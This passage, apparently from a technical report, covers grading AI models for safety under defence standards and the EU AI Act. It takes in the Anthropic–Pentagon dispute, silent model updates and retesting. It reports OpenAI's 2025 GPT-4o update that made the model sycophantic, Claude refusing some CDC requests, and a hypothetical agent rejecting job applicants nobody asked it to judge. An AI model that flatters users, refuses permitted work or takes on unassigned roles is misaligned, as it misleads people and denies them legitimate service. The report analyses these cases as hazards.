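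The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in separate courts. The dates below come from the California order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the appeal ruling.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
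|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both cases |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation under a 2018 procurement law |
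| 27 August | The California court sets aside the designation under the other law, which has a narrower definition of risk |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the narrower law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court, deciding a different question, ruled for the Pentagon (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held, in reasoning quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson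 dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deliberately subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remained in place in November, while the request for a rehearing was pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

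The two courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep its AI "trapped in amber". Both points matter to a safety engineer, because safety evidence for a version can still apply while that version stays fixed, but its replacement needs new evidence.

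### Who decides the role

The customer has to decide the model's role, since only the customer knows the system and the mission. But "all lawful uses" is not much help with grading, because it concerns the user's legal authority. For example, letting a model control a truck's brakes with no possible intervention may be lawful on a closed test track, but it is still SwCI 1, and its legality does not affect how well the model brakes.

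The provider has to decide which uses it will vouch for. A chip maker does this when it publishes a temperature limit, and a customer who wants to run the chip hotter must find its own evidence or change the design. The same approach would have worked for part of the dispute, because a contract can permit a use without the provider claiming that the use is safe. If Anthropic had removed its restriction on autonomous warfare, its opinion that Claude was not reliable enough for that use would have been just as relevant. The department would have needed its own tests and safeguards, and an official with the authority to accept the remaining risk.

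This treats the restriction as a statement about reliability, which was only partly true. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was largely about what governments should be allowed to do, so even a perfectly accurate model would not have resolved it. Providers would help integrators by stating reliability restrictions separately from moral ones, because a customer can overcome doubts about reliability with a better design or better test results, but can only accept a moral refusal or try to negotiate.

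The department's worry also belongs in a hazard analysis, because a model that refuses a proper request has failed, as in the Talk2Drive test. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one. Michael also said that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If an operation depended on such a call, the delay would be a hazard. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

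OpenAI accepted the department's wording with some limits. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces part of the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes" but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because that limit depends partly on the customer's own policy, the permitted role could grow if the department decided to require less human control, without any change to the contract or new evidence about the model.

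OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships give conditions that engineers could use more easily. A person need not approve every action, but people must make informed decisions about the types of target, the duration and the geographical area. An integrator can build a time limit or a geographic boundary into a system and test it. OpenAI also wants to consider whether reviewers have the time and understanding to intervene, much as an analyst does before placing a function in control category 2 or 3.

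### When the provider cannot see the use

Anthropic's restrictions were promises, with no technical enforcement on the department's systems. The California court describes a monitor in the government version of Claude that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The monitor also cannot block anything, so an integrator could not count it as a safeguard when choosing a control category.

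OpenAI has criticised rival AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Its own agreement restricts where its models run. AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI signs guardrailed AI deployment agreement with U.S. Department of War* reports that the models run in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one inside a drone). This restriction is easier to verify than a promise about use, but a drone with a network connection could still receive commands from a model in the cloud. OpenAI accepts that it may see little of what happens in sensitive settings, and says that government oversight officials should have access to high-risk deployments, with audit logs where the risk justifies them.

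When users run a model from downloaded weights, the provider usually cannot see how they use it. The provider also cannot suspend a customer or withdraw a faulty version, and a user can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. However, the integrator benefits from having a model that stays the same until the integrator replaces it.

Chip makers' assumptions of use work reasonably well even though chip makers cannot see inside their customers' machines. A carmaker wants its brakes to work, so it has a reason to check the supply voltage even if the chip maker will never find out. Conditions for safe use of an AI model can work the same way on a classified network, where the developer cannot see how the model is used, if the conditions are specific enough for the integrator to check. Bans on particular uses are much weaker there, because they often apply to customers who want to do what is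 banned.

The greater loss for safety is information about failures. Suppose a provider guarantees that its model will miss no more than one brake fault in 1,000, but the true rate in the field is one in 100. A depot with 50 fault notes a year has a roughly 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no misses in its first year, so most would notice nothing. If 100 depots pooled their results, they would expect about 50 misses in 5,000 notes instead of the five or fewer that the guarantee implies. A provider could pool results for customers who report their failures. On a classified network, the department would have to do this itself, then decide how much it could tell the company that trained the model.

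## Grading both model and use in European law

The EU's AI Act grades a general-purpose model by its abilities and each system built on it by its purpose. The Act would apply to a civilian haulage firm in Europe but not to the army depot, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It is still a useful comparison for defence programmes because it is in force and divides duties between the company that trains a model and the companies that use it.

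According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, the company that trains a model is the provider of the model. The company that puts a finished system on the market, such as an integrator that sells its product, is the provider of the system. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

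### The model's grade

The European Commission's guidance lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give integrators the information in Annex XII, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models.

A model is put in a higher class, "systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as amended in July 2026.

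An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly at the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the computing threshold or will cross it. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most capable despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. An open-source model in this class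 loses its exemptions.

Like the AI companies' own capability thresholds, this grade does not require the provider to know its customers. It can also partly account for common-cause failure, because Annex XIII of the Act allows the Commission to consider how widely businesses use a model when deciding whether to designate it. A high impact on the market is presumed once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

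### The system's grade

A system is either high-risk or not, with no steps in between. The grade depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions set out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes to the high-risk class:

- **Products.** The system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is such a product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.
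- **Listed uses.** The system has a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using their data to assess them automatically.

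The result can differ sharply from a defence grade. A tool that ranks applicants for an office job would be SwCI 5, because nobody's physical safety depends on it, but it is high-risk in Europe because the Act also protects fundamental rights. The depot's maintenance suggestions are SwCI 3 or 2, but a civilian workshop could probably use the same tool without it being high-risk, because the tool is not part of the truck and vehicle maintenance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For parts of the truck itself, such as a brake controller, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

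Human control also does less to lower a system's grade under European law. The depot's engineer lowered the grade of her brake system by adding a controller and other safeguards. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a system stays high-risk even if a person is involved in the decision. That makes sense in hiring, where a busy manager may just accept the system's ranking, but it removes one incentive to redesign a system so that less depends on the model.

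The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate and robust, and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before release. According to Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, train the people who oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk.

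### How Article 25 joins the two grades

A general chatbot can become part of a high-risk system without any change to the model. Article 25 determines who then takes on the provider's duties. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
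- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation. The inclusion of failure modes fills a gap in Annex XII, which does not cover them.

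However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single clause in its terms may be enough to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning a use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it if the provider's examples or advertising promote that use.

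Together, these rules mean that the duty to help rarely applies to general assistants. A provider that has not consistently excluded high-risk uses is likely to be the provider of a high-risk system already. If it has clearly excluded them, it does not have to help a customer who changes the system's purpose. The duty mainly covers cases in between, such as a system sold for one harmless job by a provider that never mentioned any other uses.

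A separate rule in Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights could probably not make such an agreement with every user, unless its licence counts as one.

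Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this rule has no exception for suppliers who forbid high-risk uses. A provider that forbids such uses could therefore have no duty to help the company that succeeds it as provider, but still have to help that company as its supplier, and the Act does not resolve this conflict.

### One chatbot in three cases

Suppose a company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and offers it to the public as a general chatbot. Its terms, examples and advertising exclude hiring and other high-risk uses.

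At first, the haulage firm uses the chatbot only to draft its newsletter. The chatbot company has the duties that come with a systemic-risk model, and it must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Neither company has the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Then a software company builds a hiring tool on the chatbot. Like a tool in Schnurr's paper, it sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the model is the same, its new purpose makes the software company the provider of a high-risk system. Because the chatbot company agreed to this use in a separate contract, it must supply documents, information about failure modes and access for testing. The haulage firm buys the tool to choose drivers and becomes a deployer. If the software company had built the tool on the bare model instead,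 it would be the provider of a new system in the ordinary way, and would rely on Annex XII and its written agreement for information.

In the third case, the firm cancels the tool, and its personnel manager tells staff to paste CVs into the general chatbot and ask for a ranking, although the terms forbid it. The firm has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer.

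| | Newsletter | Hiring tool | Hiring against the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Systemic-risk duties for the model; tell users it is a machine | Systemic-risk duties; written agreement and help for the software company | Systemic-risk duties; no duty to help the firm as its successor |
| Software company | Not involved | All duties of a high-risk provider | Not involved |
| Haulage firm | No high-risk duties | Duties of a deployer | Probably the duties of both provider and deployer |

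In the third case, the firm would have to write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment for a chatbot that it cannot inspect, with no right to the chatbot company's help. It could not realistically do this, so it would have to stop using the chatbot this way or go back to the hiring tool. That is a reasonable result if the firm knows the law, but a small haulage firm may not realise that a manager's instruction has made it the provider of an AI system.

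The answer also depends on things the firm does not control. If the chatbot company's website had shown a manager ranking CVs, the chatbot would be high-risk under the draft guidelines despite the ban. The chatbot company would then have the provider's duties, and the firm would be only a deployer, although it would still be breaking its contract. Terms that set conditions on a use without banning it could have a similar effect. For example, Google's rule on human supervision does not exclude employment decisions.

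### Purposes that nobody has stated

The third case is fairly clear because a manager gave an order. Schnurr describes a harder one, in which a company gives all its staff a general assistant. The personnel department still ranks candidates by hand, but some staff use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear when this becomes a change of purpose. A summary may only be preparation for a person's assessment, but a comparison could well count as profiling, and staff can move from one to the other by adding a sentence to the prompt.

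The person who changes a model's role is usually not responsible for its grade, as with the driver who asked the newsletter assistant about soft brakes.

Schnurr warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. His paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties. The warning is still fair, since few employers could carry out a provider's duties for a chatbot. But a high threshold would leave some job applicants unprotected, because an employer could avoid those duties by never formally adopting the chatbot for hiring.

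An agent's purpose may change without anyone deliberately changing it. If the haulage firm gives an agent access to its email and tells it to keep the night shift fully staffed, the agent might rank applicants and reject some, though nobody set it up as a hiring tool. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance on who would be responsible.

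The Commission holds that the existing rules on models and systems already cover agents. It can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. That would make the model's provider consider the dangers of agents in general, but not whether one firm's agent treats job applicants fairly. It might be better to judge an agent's role by what it has permission to do, which is also easier to check than what the firm intends. A firm that lets its agent send rejection letters has given it a role in hiring, whatever the agent's stated purpose.

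The original provider may never learn of such changes. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to directly require a customer to report a new purpose.

### Computing power as a measure of ability

The model's grade is easier to assign because a provider can count training operations, but the count is a poor measure of what the model can do. In December 2026 Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more computing power, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that many models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure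 includes the later stages of training.

The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, so the statement does not show that any Claude model falls below it. The statement is a bigger problem for laws that set the threshold at 10²⁶, which McCandlish said could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California AI law, SB 53, but it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

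The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations could develop the same problem soon. Suppose better algorithms cut the training computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and would fall below the threshold soon after that. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, the model would fall below the threshold in about 15 months.

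The legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. A 2028 model that matches today's best could be just as dangerous as they are now, but it might no longer be among the most advanced. Someone worried about what a model can do in absolute terms would therefore want the Commission to lower the threshold, while someone applying the Act's definition literally might want it raised. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

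The training-compute count is better for flagging models for review than for grading them. A provider can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only after training. Under the AI Act, a provider can contest the grade of a weak model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a strong model below it. The second remedy is less reliable because someone must first recognise how capable the model is.

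Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies use loss to help set common limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after that stage, but has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for later training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

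### What applies in December 2026

Only the rules for models are fully in operation. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the revised timetable. The European Commission gives the dates for the model rules.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
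| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Until December 2027, the software company and the haulage firm have no high-risk duties in any of the three cases. Nobody yet has practical experience of how the two grades work together.

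Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for the Act, on quality management for providers of AI systems. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and was pointing their providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

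The guidelines on high-risk classification are also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that consultation would close on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted it by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when an employer becomes a provider by using a general assistant.

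## Regrading when the provider changes the model

The depot's engineer tested her redesigned truck with one version of the model. If that model runs in the provider's data centre, the provider can replace it overnight without anyone touching the truck. She then has to decide whether the model is still SwCI 2 and whether her test results are still valid.

### How a hosted model changes

Some model names are aliases for the newest version. Google switched its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An integrator who uses an alias accepts every update in advance. An integrator can instead request a specific version, which remains available until the provider retires it.

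Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google often sends requests for a retired Gemini model to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for only eight weeks. In July, Google had used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a "stable" model name, and said that stable models "usually don't change". Google gave no earlier warning in its release notes, though it may have emailed customers.

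In September, Google said its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Google gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

The software around a model can also change. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID. But it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which chooses each piece of text from the model's predictions. A stricter chemistry filter, for example, could send more of the depot's brake-fluid messages from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 without changing the model ID.

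A replacement model may also lack a setting the tests relied on. Engineers often set a model's "temperature" to zero to make its replies less random, but Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

### What providers promise in December 2026

| Service | Fixed versions | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay fixed for each model ID | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
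| OpenAI | Offers dated versions, such as the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised ones; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Google, Gemini API | Stable models "usually don't change" | At least 2 weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models | Fail or go to another model |
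| Google Cloud, as of May 2026 | Stable versions, most with a listed retirement date | Google sets the date after it releases the next stable version | Typically fail |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. In its list of retirements, it also gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, from 14 October to 14 January, with no reason for giving less than six. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it runs, while Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services have their own.

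All these periods are short compared with the service life of military equipment. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months from release to retirement. At that rate, a truck in service for 20 years would go through about 17 models.

Rerouting suits the newsletter because the office doesn't have to do anything. For the brakes, an error is usually safer. The engineer designed the truck to stop if the model's requests stop, so errors from a retired model trigger a response she has already tested. Rerouting would instead return plausible answers from a model that is new to her. If the provider's replies name the model that produced them, her wrapper can check the name and treat a mismatch as a failure.

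### An old grade and missing evidence

Replacing the model in the redesigned truck doesn't change the severity of the mishap or the model's control category, so the model's grade is still SwCI 2.

The evidence from the hazard analysis, the inspection of the conventional controller and the tests of the radar brake is still valid, because none of it depended on the model's behaviour. But the engineer can no longer rely on her measurements of how often the model misses an obstacle, how quickly it replies or how often it refuses a request. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives a similar warning about compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one customers are using. On a strict reading of the defence standard, the SwCI 2 testing is incomplete for the new model, so the programme has to record a serious risk until someone repeats the tests.

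An update can change the grade, sometimes because it improves the model. Suppose the new version summarises brake logs so well that the officer at the gate stops asking for the separate pressure test and the inspector's measurements. The model was in control category 3 only because of those checks, so its grade rises from SwCI 2 to the more critical SwCI 1. The engineer can watch for this by counting how many trucks leave with all the results on file.

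Rerouting can remove a safeguard less visibly. If the depot summarised its logs with Gemini 3.7 Flash and checked the summaries with Gemini 3.8 Flash, both jobs have used the same model since October. The two models were never fully independent, because they came from one company, but now the checker has all the same defects as the model it checks.

A change in speed can also change the grade. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google says can take longer on complex tasks. If a category 2 function becomes so slow that its operator no longer has time to intervene, it moves to category 1. That would raise its grade from SwCI 2 to SwCI 1 if the worst credible result is critical, but a function whose worst credible result is catastrophic would already be SwCI 1.

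### OpenAI's sycophancy update

The best-documented bad update is OpenAI's change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

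OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the positive results and released the update. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards, it said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, and would announce even subtle updates.

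A driver who tells the newsletter assistant that the brakes feel soft but are probably fine needs it to disagree. A sycophantic version might answer every factual question about brakes correctly and still tell the driver to go ahead and drive. The integrator's tests would miss this too, unless they included drivers hoping for a particular answer.

### Other measurements of changed behaviour

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected at the time that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou counted those replies as failures without testing whether the code inside was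 correct.

The objection is right about GPT-4's ability, but an integrator's software would still have stopped working if it ran GPT-4's output directly, however good the code in that output was.

Some apparent changes in a model are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The way researchers ask questions can also affect the results. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores shifted from one day to the next, most likely because the order of the questions had changed. Mistral's scores kept drifting, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month.

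More recent tests have found that models changed while their names stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one model name that the provider could point at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

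Dated versions should be more stable but may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute the difference to a silent update, having confirmed that the procedure and the model name were the same. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

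*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are pinned. It compared the same fixed version in June and August. When the researchers requested low effort, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and in none of the August trials. One component of its yes-no bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

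These studies give integrators good reason to retest a model after an update, and to retest it occasionally even when the provider has not announced one. None of them estimates how often an update makes a system dangerous.

### The cost of retesting

To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails less than once in a million requests, roughly where the defence standard's "improbable" level begins, the engineer would need about three million independent tests with no failures. This figure comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for the calculation behind the provider's 2,995 notes. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence.

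If each test costs one cent, three million cost $30,000. Determining the right answers costs much more, because an expert who needs a minute for each one would spend 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. The engineer can reuse those answers for the next version, since whether a brake line is leaking doesn't depend on which model reads the log, but she has to run all the tests again. Google put four versions of Gemini Flash on general release between 19 May and 2 September 2026. An integrator who adopted each one would have had to run 12 million tests in less than four months.

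Even a model with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million tests. After one failure, the engineer would need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

The truck's design can reduce the testing needed for each update. If independent safeguards fail only once in every 1,000 times they are needed, the model has to meet a limit of only one failure in 1,000, so the engineer needs about 3,000 tests instead of three million. She doesn't have to retest the safeguards after each update, because the provider cannot change them.

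### Choosing the right inputs

The count is valid only if the tests resemble the requests the model will receive. The Department of Defense generally prefers numerical data to judgement when estimating the probability of a mishap, but only if the data is "appropriate and representative".

Suppose the engineer takes all three million test logs from the summer. Frozen sensors produce odd readings in winter, and the logs with those readings make up a tenth of the year's total. If the new version gets one in 1,000 of them wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the limit, even if the model passed every summer test.

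Artificial data can cause a similar problem. If she has 3,000 real logs and rewords each one 1,000 times, she will have three million tests. But if the model's mistakes depend on the readings rather than the wording, each set of 1,000 will tend to pass or fail together. Her tests would then support a limit closer to one in 1,000 than one in a million.

Her own records are the most representative, but she has few of them. A model with the 0.6% miss rate that local abbreviations caused in the earlier example would still have a 74% chance of getting all 50 of a year's fault notes right. She needs the provider's large test to have enough cases, and the local notes to look for problems the provider could not have known about.

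*RADE* (2026) similarly recommends combining a fixed set of tests for every update with a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The fixed set makes versions comparable, while the fresh set also guards against overfitting the model or its instructions to the old questions.

### Change control under the defence standard

Under section 4.3.8 of the defence standard, the Department of Defense requires the program office to keep looking for hazards after a system enters service, for the rest of the system's life. The office must consider changes to hardware, software, interfaces, users and missions, among other things. It must also have procedures that keep the people who manage risk informed, for example by including them in configuration control, the process for approving and recording changes.

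This would cover the officer who stopped asking for other checks as well as a new model version. However, a hosted model can change without going through the depot's configuration control. A recorded model ID is not enough, so *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* advises researchers to also record the date and some "behavioral anchors". For anchors, the engineer could use 50 questions that the tested version always answers the same way, and ask them again every night. If an update changed 5% of such answers, she would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one change. If it changed 0.1%, her chance would be only about 5%, so the nightly check can detect a replaced model but cannot show that a new one is safe.

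When she knows about an update, she can compare the versions directly. *RADE* defines behavioural drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a person. Suppose the old version, run twice on 1,000 brake logs, gives different outcomes on 70, and the new version's outcomes differ from the old one's on 80. Those 80 differences are hardly more than the old version's own variation between runs. But if 12 of them are changes from "hold" to "release", she should read those 12 logs before doing anything else. The measure also misses some changes, such as when both versions answer a question but give different answers.

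This comparison requires access to both versions at once. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch. Customers also need to keep their tests in a tool that the provider cannot retire. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another one.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an approved medical device. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again each time.

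Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan for changing a device should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wants to make changes outside the plan generally has to apply again.

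A defence programme could borrow this structure. For the model that reads mechanics' notes at the gate, a plan might look like this:

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | A newer version from the same provider, with the same instructions, permissions and two possible answers, "flag" and "clear" |
| Tests | The 2,995 labelled notes from the provider's test, plus all the depot's own fault notes from the past year |
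| Pass mark | No missed faults, no large rise in false alarms, and every answer within the time limit |
| Effect on the system | Confirm that the officer's other checks do not use the new model, and that officers still carry them out |
| If the new version fails | Keep the old version if it is available; otherwise, read the notes by hand |
| Changes outside the plan | Any new tool, permission or role, which requires a new grade |

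The official who accepts the risk could approve this plan once, so the depot would not have to reopen the whole analysis for every new model version. The last row works much like the re-evaluation triggers in the review of DeepMind's safety case.

The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer decides when to install an update. *Test Before You Deploy* makes the same assumption when it proposes automatic gates that block a new version until it meets the integrator's safety and performance standards. Neither approach works if the provider reroutes requests before the tests are finished. Google's customers have two weeks between the announcement about Gemini 4 Argon and the switch to Carbon. The depot could negotiate a longer overlap, pay for dedicated capacity where a provider offers it, or run downloaded weights on its own computers. It would still need enough trained people to read the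 notes by hand, because a new version may fail its tests after the old one is no longer available.

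## Regrading after fine-tuning, new tools or a new role

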